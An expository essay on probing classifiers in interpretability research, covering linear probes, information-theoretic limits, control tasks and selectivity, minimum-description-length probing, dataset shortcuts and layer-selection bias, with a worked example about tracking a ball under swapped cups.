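# Probing for a latent variable behind a model's performance, and the controls that show it is real

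## What a probe measures and what it leaves undecided

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, combines them using many adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new vector on. The vectors between input and output are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses what the activations represent, so a network can perform very well without it being clear how. Probing is one way to study what the activations represent. Researchers pick a property of the input, keep the network's weights fixed, and record its activations on many inputs for which they know the property's value. They then train a second, much smaller model, called the probe, to predict that value from the activations alone.

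Most probes are linear. If *a* is the vector of activations at some layer and the property has *k* possible values, the probe computes

softmax(W*a* + b)

where W is a matrix of weights with one row for each value and b is a vector of *k* biases, or fixed offsets. The sum W*a* + b gives every value a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training picks the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, with *p* the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. When the property is a number rather than a category, the softmax drops out and the probe is a linear regression. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for these classifiers. They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which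 take a reading and leave the network as it was.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. They trained recurrent networks on bracketed arithmetic such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The network reads one symbol at a time, updates a hidden state of 15 numbers after each, and outputs the expression's value at the end, here −1. Most networks of the better-performing type also worked on new expressions, including ones longer than any in training, though their errors grew slowly with length.

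Halfway through an expression, the hidden state could hold different numbers depending on the procedure the network uses. One possible procedure finishes each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished subtotals on a stack. Another keeps a single running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. After the 3 in the example, the stack procedure holds −1 (the value of 2 − 3) and the running total is 6 (5 − 2 + 3). Neither number appears in the input, and the training signal contained only final answers. Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes for both. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true running total, compared with 0.52 for the stack procedure. They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy and that this explains its accuracy.

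Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2022), traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, and Alain and Bengio arrived at the idea for image models. Studies of sentence embeddings soon gave the method a stable form. Belinkov found that researchers took a good score to show the quality of a representation, its readability, or the extractability of something in it, often without defining any of these terms. Sometimes they also took it to show how the model performs its task.

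### Three claims in one sentence

"The network tracks the running total" can mean three things. It may mean only that some probe can predict the total from the activations better than chance. It may mean that the network has learned to encode the total, so that its activations provide information about it beyond what the input and the probe supply. Or it may mean that the network uses this encoding, which is the only one of the three claims that implies the running total drives the performance. If the network does use it, changing the encoding should change the answers in the way the variable predicts. For example, raising the encoded total by 3 in the middle of an expression should make the final answer 3 higher.

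Philosophers have made a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern bears information about the thing, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the thing. The 2025 paper has close counterparts to the first two criteria but rejects the third, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a particular task. Neither set of criteria covers whether training put the information there. This omission matters for probing because a pattern can very easily bear information about something.

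### The data-processing argument

Let Z be the variable of interest, X the input and A the activations. The mutual information between Z and A is

I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty about it, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen A. The network computes A from X and from nothing else about Z. The data-processing inequality then gives

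I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X).

Computation on the input cannot add information about Z. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of the savannah. Whether it shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can supply that bit if the picture lacks it. Yet in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probe's error fell steadily from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. Information could only stay level or fall from layer to layer, so the gain in accuracy must have come from something else. Alain and Bengio argue that the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

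Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pushed the argument further. They considered BERT, an early transformer language model, and assumed that it never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If so, the map *f* from sentences to activations has an inverse, and the inequality applies twice:

I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; *f*⁻¹(A)) = I(Z; X).

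The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, regardless of what BERT has learned. On this reading, we know whether the activations contain information about syntax before we train a probe.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that these models almost surely give different prompts different final-token vectors. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting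 of the weights separates the prompts. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one, and gradient descent does not make the vectors coincide. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts without finding two with the same vector, and they recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Because the theorem covers networks before any training, random weights already preserve everything in the input, and a probe that finds information in a network is not evidence that the network learned it.

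A sufficiently powerful probe can then find anything in the activations that could be worked out from the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay on joint work with Percy Liang, compares this to training a network to label a camera's pictures, which leads nobody to conclude that the camera learned to classify images. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend the strongest probe available, because a probe's cross-entropy yields a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They hold that there is "no difference" between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

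That follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But mutual information is a poor guide to whether training built anything, as a result in the same paper suggests. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context, as sources for part-of-speech tags. In theory, BERT's vectors carry at least as much information about the tags, because they determine the word. Yet the estimated gain from BERT was negative in six of eleven languages. This happened because the data were finite and the probes were imperfect, extracting information more easily from some representations than others. Pimentel and colleagues end by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

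*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. Intercepted messages in cipher have high mutual information with an enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting them creates usable information without increasing the mutual information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. A linear probe's accuracy is best understood as an estimate of how much usable information a linear function, fitted to a particular dataset, can get out of the activations. To say that a model has learned to encode a variable is then a substantial claim, that training made the variable more available than it was in the input or in a random network. Supporting that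 claim requires a comparison with those baselines, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide.

### Rival explanations of a high score

When a model answers well and a probe predicts the hidden variable with high accuracy, there are still four other explanations to rule out before concluding that the variable explains the answers.

The probe may have learned the task itself, so its accuracy depends on what it can learn as well as on what the activations contain. If the activations reveal which word the model has just read, a flexible probe can memorise a part of speech for each word and score well, even if the model doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word an arbitrary label to measure how well a probe can memorise labels in this way.

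A second possibility is that the input already contained the answer. Part of speech is again the standard example, because most words are barely ambiguous. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. Even on grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT's advantage was at most about 12 per cent, in English. Untrained layers can also lower a probe's error. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its random layers.

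A probe may also read a variable that merely correlates with the one it is meant to detect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A subtler case arises in the arithmetic network. When every bracket opens at the start of an expression, as in ((8 − 2) + 3), the stack procedure and the running total hold the same number at every step. Hupkes and colleagues report that their running-total probe did excellently on these expressions and poorly on those that nest to the right, where the two procedures hold different numbers. The overall gap between 0.95 and 0.52 still favours the running total, but the probe's best results come from expressions that cannot distinguish the two procedures.

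Finally, a model may encode a property without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models that needed it.

A network can also perform a task well while barely using an obviously relevant variable that a probe can decode. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of nested brackets of 20 kinds. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open, and the models did so at least 98 per cent of the time over gaps of ten positions or more. A probe decoded nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted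 and true values, but deleting the probe's directions from the activations barely affected performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points in the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by about one.

Even here, calling the decodable geometry "idle" may be too strong. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the vectors that the network uses to compute attention, attention to the correct bracket collapsed. The network seems to use the geometry at one point in the computation and not need it at another, so a finding that it is unused applies only to the place where someone intervened.

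Larger models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its parent category were linearly decodable in all four language models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over word predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features and compared those that a truthfulness probe weights heavily with those that affect the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 per cent for random ones.

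A low probe score also does not show that a model ignores a variable. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of vision models trained to count objects, swapping activations flips the prediction even where a probe recovers little of the count. The probe may be too weak, or those activations may carry an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count. The paper also reports the converse, final-layer activations from which a probe recovers the count accurately although swapping them no longer changes the prediction.

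## Defining the variable and building the dataset

A probe can score well on almost any network if one value of the variable is far more common than the others, or if a single phrase in the text reveals the value. A better probe doesn't fix these problems with the dataset. Researchers prevent them before any training, when they decide what the variable is, which examples to write, which activations to record and how to divide them.

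The variable must meet three conditions. A researcher must be able to compute its value for every example, the input must not state that value, and the claim that the model tracks the variable must imply a prediction about which answers the model gets right. Without such a prediction, the model's behaviour could never be evidence against the claim.

Suppose three cups stand at places A, B and C, with a ball under the cup at A. A text gives this starting position, lists a series of swaps ("swap A and B", "swap B and C") and asks where the ball is. The variable is the ball's current place. The text states it only at the start, but a few lines of code can compute it after every swap. A model that tracks the ball should do equally well wherever the ball ends up, while a model that always answers A will be right only when the ball ends up at A.

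Outside toy problems, even defining the variable takes work. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models assign responsibility and blame. Before probing, they took five variables from psychological theory. One was intention, which can mean either that a person acted deliberately or that the person wanted the outcome, and they chose the first meaning. They fixed each variable's value as they wrote their controlled scenarios and left it blank where the variable did not apply. How the labels are coded also matters. In a board game, "black" and "belongs to the player to move" are different variables even when they describe the same square.

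### Auditing the cups for shortcuts

Suppose all three swaps are equally likely. After one or more swaps the ball is equally likely to be in any of the three places, so guessing the starting place scores one third. Now suppose that 60 per cent of swaps are B with C, and 20 per cent each are A with B and A with C. A ball at A stays there only if the swap is B with C, and a ball elsewhere returns to A through just one of the three swaps. If *p* is the chance that the ball is at A, the chance after one more swap is

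0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

If *p* starts at 1, this gives 60, 44 and 37.6 per cent after one, two and three swaps. A probe's 60 per cent accuracy after one swap might therefore reflect only the imbalance, even though it is well above the supposed chance level of 33 per cent.

An audit also covers other simple rules. One applies only the last swap to the starting place. Another counts how often each swap occurs and ignores the order.

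| Rule | Swaps | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting place | equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Starting place | 60/20/20 | 60% | 44% | 37.6% |
| Last swap only | equally likely | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Last swap only | 60/20/20 | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Best order-blind rule | equally likely | 100% | 67% | 63% |

Making the swaps equally likely defeats the first two rules from the second swap onwards, but not the third, which counts how often each swap occurs and ignores the order. Three of the nine possible pairs of swaps repeat the same swap and so leave the ball at A. In the other six, the order determines which of two places the ball ends up in, so a guess is right half the time. Counting therefore gets six out of nine right on average. With three swaps it gets 17 out of 27 right, or about 63 per cent, so a probe with 60 per cent accuracy would be far better than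 chance but worse than counting.

One remedy is to keep only the sequences that contain each swap exactly once. The swaps can be ordered in six ways, and the ball ends up in each place in two of them, so counting swaps no longer helps predict where the ball is. But the last swap now does. If it is B with C, the ball never ends up at A, and a guess between B and C is right half the time.

The same thing happens in real datasets. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for how often a given letter occurs in a word. Their first dataset balanced the counts, which meant that high counts came from long words. Word length alone predicted the answer 44 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for always giving the most common answer. When they then balanced length, about half of the items with three occurrences were about the letter e,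 and the number of repeated letters in a word still predicted the answer 59 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the best predictor that used just the word fell to 40 per cent only after they had also controlled for the letter and the number of repeated letters. Probes beat that predictor in 14 of the 16 models, compared with 2 of 16 on the original dataset.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading if nobody has checked the dataset for easy cases. In 2021 Belinda Li and others reported that a probe could recover 75 to 76 per cent of the states of seven beakers from a language model that had read a description of liquids being poured and drained. Kim and Schuster (2023) reexamined the data in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the probed states were the same as at the start. Another large group were empty beakers, which can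 be identified from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8 per cent on these two groups, which together made up 87.6 per cent of the data, and 3.1 per cent on the rest.

Because the setup could have been at fault, Kim and Schuster did not conclude that models cannot track states. They wrote new texts about objects moving between boxes and left out any instruction that empties a box, so that no single phrase reveals the answer. In their tests, only models trained extensively on code could do this task without further training. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) has since found the ability in much smaller models.

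The choice of variable can also remove a shortcut. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to give the full arrangement of several objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models learned to use whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of all arrangements. With three different balls under the cups, knowing this would cut six possible arrangements to three. But it doesn't help locate a single ball when all swaps are equally likely.

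### Which token and which layer to read

A transformer has a separate vector of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and a probe usually takes one of these vectors as input. In a decoder-only model, the activations at a swap sentence cannot depend on a question that comes later. If the model computes the ball's location only after the question appears, a probe on the swap sentences may fail to recover the location even though the model answers correctly.

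In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed the box texts at the last token before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached an accuracy near 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3 for objects that the text had mentioned. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers what it needs about one box at the end, rather than tracking all the boxes as it reads. "The contents of the queried box" and "the contents of every box" are therefore different variables, and only the first is readily decodable at this token.

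Information at the answer position may already have been present at an earlier word. Acharya and colleagues therefore also probed each word's own tokens in a sentence that asks nothing, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' In all 16 models, probes on these tokens predicted the word's first and last letters better than the word-only predictors did. It is also possible to probe the wrong token by mistake. Their code at first read the wrong position in Gemma-2, whose tokenizer adds padding on the left. They noticed because Gemma-2-9B named first letters correctly 10 per cent of the time in batches but every time when it generated text freely.

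A hypothesis about a model's algorithm can predict what a probe should recover at each layer. Setting out those predictions beforehand gives a harder test than searching for the layer with the highest score. Li and colleagues worked out the predictions for several possible algorithms. If the model composes one rearrangement per layer, a probe at layer *l* should recover the state for a fraction *l*/*T* of the positions in a sequence of length *T*. If each layer merges neighbouring groups of rearrangements, the fraction should be 2^*l*/*T*. With eight steps, a probe at the third layer should recover the state at three of the eight positions under the first algorithm and at all eight under the second. They found the doubling pattern, and no evidence of a model that works through the steps one layer at a time.

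### Keeping related examples together

A random split often fails to give a probe test examples that were not in its training data. Three swaps allow only 27 sequences. If a thousand texts differ only in names and wording, each sequence appears about 37 times, and a random split puts nearly all 27 in both the training and test sets. The probe can then memorise the outcome of each sequence. The remedy is to assign whole sequences to folds (the parts of the data that cross-validation tests on in turn) and to keep all activations from one text in the same fold.

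Acharya and colleagues trained a probe to predict a word's most frequent letter from Qwen3-8B's activations. With a pool of about 100 words, it scored 100 per cent on a random split but 36 per cent when the test words were absent from training, barely above the 31 per cent from always giving the most common answer. The 36 per cent was also misleading, because each fold had only about 26 training words. With a pool of 6,000 words, and test words still held out, the probe scored 84.5 per cent, against 25.6 per cent for the most common answer. The paper acknowledges that training and test words can still overlap in this split, because a held-out word can end in the same token as a training word.

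Leakage between training and test data sometimes barely changes the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in an arithmetic problem contained an error. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Their 1,400 texts came from 500 problems, so versions of the same problem could appear in both training and test data. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the analysis with all versions of a problem in the same fold. The AUC was above 0.99 for every model in that comparison and changed by at most 0.003.

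A probe can still learn the features of a template when individual problems are held out. Goel and colleagues also trained on four kinds of error, such as adding one to the right result, and tested on the fifth. AUC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out kind in every model. Yu and colleagues trained on seven types of social scenario and tested on the eighth. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English so that a translation could not leak its answer. A comparable test for the cups example would train on texts about cups and test on texts about people changing seats.

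### The cost of picking the best layer

If a researcher probes every layer of a model and reports the highest test score, that score is biased upwards. For example, if none of a model's 32 layers has any information about a two-valued variable, each probe's accuracy on 200 balanced test items varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer is expected to score about 57 per cent. A single layer chosen beforehand would score that high only about one time in fifty. With 2,000 test items, the expected best score falls to about 52 per cent.

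Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their scores are correlated and the real bias is smaller. Acharya and colleagues put it between 0.001 and 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger bias in networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Some of that drop probably came from choosing a poor layer on the validation data, since one of the benchmarks had only four test subjects. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer chosen on the test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one chosen on the validation data did worse than the output layer.

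The remedy is to choose the layer on a separate selection set, then score it once on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, before using its evaluation sets. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation also keeps layer selection separate from scoring. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to test whether a model's activations before it writes any code predict whether the code will pass its tests. He split 444 programming tasks 50 times, each time choosing the layer by cross-validation on four fifths of the tasks and scoring it on the remaining fifth. The average AUC was 0.881. The most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16 of the 50 splits, so this average measures the performance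 of the whole procedure rather than of any one layer.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, probed for whether code was correct in models that write by repeatedly revising partly masked text. They kept all attempts at a problem in one fold, but they chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, and they list the lack of a holdout set as a limitation. In one model, on 95 attempts at 19 problems, the probe reached an AUC of 0.842 and a simple measure of the model's confidence reached 0.838. Layer selection could easily produce that lead of 0.004. But the bias favours the probe, so it does not weaken their main conclusion that probes had no consistent advantage over confidence.

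### What to write down in advance

Researchers can bias a result by trying several layers, metrics, baselines and readings of the hypothesis and keeping whichever gives the best result, so it helps to fix all of these before seeing the data. The metric needs particular care when one label dominates. In the box texts, at most three of 100 objects are in any box, so a probe that always answers "absent" is right at least 97 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for only the objects that the text mentions.

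A criterion written in advance is most useful when the result is tempting. In the main experiment by Acharya and colleagues, putting a question before a word made the word's last letter easier to decode in all 16 models, as if the model were preparing its answer. For a follow-up that compared two word orders directly, they specified that the effect had to appear in at least 12 models and that a harmless change to the preceding words should make almost no difference. The effect appeared in 11, and the harmless change made about as much difference as the question had, so they reported a null result. Goel and colleagues hypothesized in advance that a lasting error signal would predict a wrong final answer better than a brief peak, and they had to report that this was false. Jeon and colleagues adopted their layer rule after seeing their first results, so they call their study exploratory.

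To test whether a model tracks the ball in the cups task, researchers could use sequences of six swaps, with each of the three possible swaps equally likely at every step. This gives 729 sequences, none of which should appear in more than one data split. They would choose the layer to probe on a selection set and report accuracy on the test set, separately for sequences that return the ball to A and those that do not. They would compare the probe with the starting-place, last-swap and order-blind rules, a simple classifier that sees only the text, and a probe on an untrained network. They would reject the hypothesis that the model tracks the ball if either the probe fails to beat the best of these by at least five percentage points when the ball ends up away from A, or the model's answers are no more accurate when the probe is right than when it is wrong.

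## Measuring how much the probe learns by itself

A part-of-speech probe may be trained on close to a million tagged words, and it can score well just by memorising a tag for each word. Testing on new sentences does not prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels with no linguistic meaning.

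### Random labels for words

In their control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word type (a distinct word, such as "run"). They draw each tag with a probability equal to its frequency in the real data, so the random labels are about as unbalanced as the real ones. They then relabel the whole corpus, giving a word its random tag wherever it occurs. "Run" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence, whether it is really a noun or a verb there. They train a new probe of the same design to predict the random tags from the same activations, and test it on other sentences.

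Because each word's tag is drawn independently, neither grammar nor the tags of other words help predict it. The probe has to identify each word and output the tag it had in training. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training, so its highest possible score is the share of test words that did, plus a few correct guesses.

The selectivity of a probe is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

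A low value means that the probe could have reached a similar score by memorising, not that it did. Memorising helps less on the real task, where the same word can have different tags in different sentences. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that a lookup table of words and their tags was right for 86 per cent of the words in an English corpus. A probe that scores 97 per cent on real tags must be doing more than memorising each word's tag, even if it can also learn random tags almost perfectly.

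Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers that give each word a vector depending on its context. These are the results for the first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
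| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking that layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and removed more than half of the extra memorisation. Most of the larger probe's capacity was therefore unnecessary for the real task.

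Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2 per cent shows. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) reports that a single linear layer on top of a network's features can learn random labels for individual training examples with high accuracy.

### Which restrictions helped

Hewitt and Liang tried several common ways to keep a probe from fitting its training data too closely. Small hidden layers worked well, as did low-rank weight matrices, which force a linear probe to pass everything through a few numbers. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped only at some strengths. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for part of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairs.

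Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training. It did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective, and stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for part of speech. Both methods aim to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy. But a probe that has memorised a word's tag also performs well on that word in the test set, so the gap is a poor guide to this kind of memorisation.

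The second task was to find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random label would not work for sentences of different lengths. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last word.

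On this task, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0 per cent on the real heads and 82.4 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but in its results table that figure is for the probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so it learned the random behaviours slightly better than the syntax. When tuned for selectivity, it scored 90.5 and 84.3. The more powerful probe had a real advantage in accuracy on grammatical heads, which it lacked on parts of speech, and restricting it reduced that advantage.

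### How selectivity reversed the ranking of two layers

Earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, scoring 97.2 per cent against 96.6 on the second. But its accuracy on random tags fell further between the layers, from 71.2 to 65.2, so selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4.

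They suggest that the first layer leads because it is closer to the input, which makes word identity easier to read there. A probe could then rely more on the word itself and less on any representation of its grammatical role. The paper describes the second layer as more selective for every probe and both tasks, but in its own figures the bilinear probe's selectivity for grammatical heads was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

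The reversal casts doubt on the original ranking but doesn't establish the opposite one. A layer can have higher selectivity just because words are harder to identify from its activations, even if it represents grammar no better. Selectivity is therefore most informative for comparing two probes on the same activations.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

Accuracy records how well a probe does after training, but not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations *x*, but only the sender has the labels *y*. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe that gives label *yᵢ* the probability *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*), the labels would cost

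−Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

bits. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the examples. A confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a label with probability one half costs one bit.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however, so its cost has to be included. The online code does this without sending any weights. The sender and receiver agree on a probe design, its starting weights and a training procedure, and divide the *n* labels into blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂, and so on up to *t*_S = *n*. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the second. They then retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and continue in this way to the end. If there are *K* possible labels, the total length is

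L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(*y* from *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | *x* from *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁),

where *i* runs from 1 to S − 1 and *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* examples. Each block thus tests a probe on labels that it has not yet seen. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap.

For example, take 800 labels with two equally common values, and two layers, P and Q, of the same model. After training on all 800 labels, the probes on both layers reach 95 per cent accuracy and need 0.3 bits per label. They differ in how many examples it took them to get there:

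| Labels sent | Bits per label, layer P | Bits per label, layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 320 bits | 560 bits |

Encoding the labels would take 800 bits without a probe. With the fully trained probe already available, it would take 800 × 0.3 = 240 bits for either layer. Voita and Titov interpret the online length minus these 240 bits as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself, which is 80 for layer P and 320 for layer Q. The variable is much easier to learn from P, even though accuracy is the same for both layers.

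Voita and Titov also applied the method to the control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the word vectors below the recurrent layers, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7). But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was never shorter than the code for the real tags.

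A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses more bits for weights that need high precision, which encourages the probe to drop unnecessary units. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, the trained probe kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags. The method found a small probe automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for one by hand.

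Code length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. Voita and Titov found that the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from ELMo's first layer and 115 from its second, so part of speech was easier to learn from the first. But the same probe was more selective on the second layer (7.9 points against 5.6). These results are compatible because anything that helps predict the tags, including word identity, shortens the code. The random tags also had a shorter code on the first layer (515 kilobits against 717), which supports the idea that words are easier to recognise there.

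Code length also depends on the researcher's choices. The online code depends on the training procedure and the number of examples. The variational code depends on a prior, which is an assumption about which weights are likely before training. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a researcher could choose a prior to favour almost any probe.

### Simple or powerful probes

Supporters of simple probes want to know what a model has made easy to extract. Later layers of the model can use information in that form without much further work, and a simple probe has less room to solve the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues instead want to know how much information the activations contain, and they recommend the most accurate probe available. An equation from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, helps to show where the two sides differ:

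cross-entropy of the probe = H(Z) − I(Z; A) + KL.

H(Z) and I(Z; A) are the entropy and mutual information from the data-processing argument. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best ones computable from the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that a low cross-entropy can come either from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang were right to separate the two.

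This does not fully answer Pimentel and colleagues. With the activations fixed, a better probe can only bring the KL term closer to zero. It cannot add information, so a good score on new data still proves that the information was there. But a decoder-only model almost surely preserves its whole input with or without training, so I(Z; A) is the same for a trained network and a random one. Any difference in cross-entropy between them must then come from the KL term. Researchers who ask what training has built are therefore interested in the KL term, which Pimentel and colleagues treat as estimation error.

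Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task is best solved by a lookup table with no learned weights, so probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at memorising. They question why this should be a virtue, since much of knowing a language is memorising words. The objection is reasonable for part of speech, but weaker for a variable such as which of three cups hides a ball, because its value changes from text to text and isn't fixed for any word.

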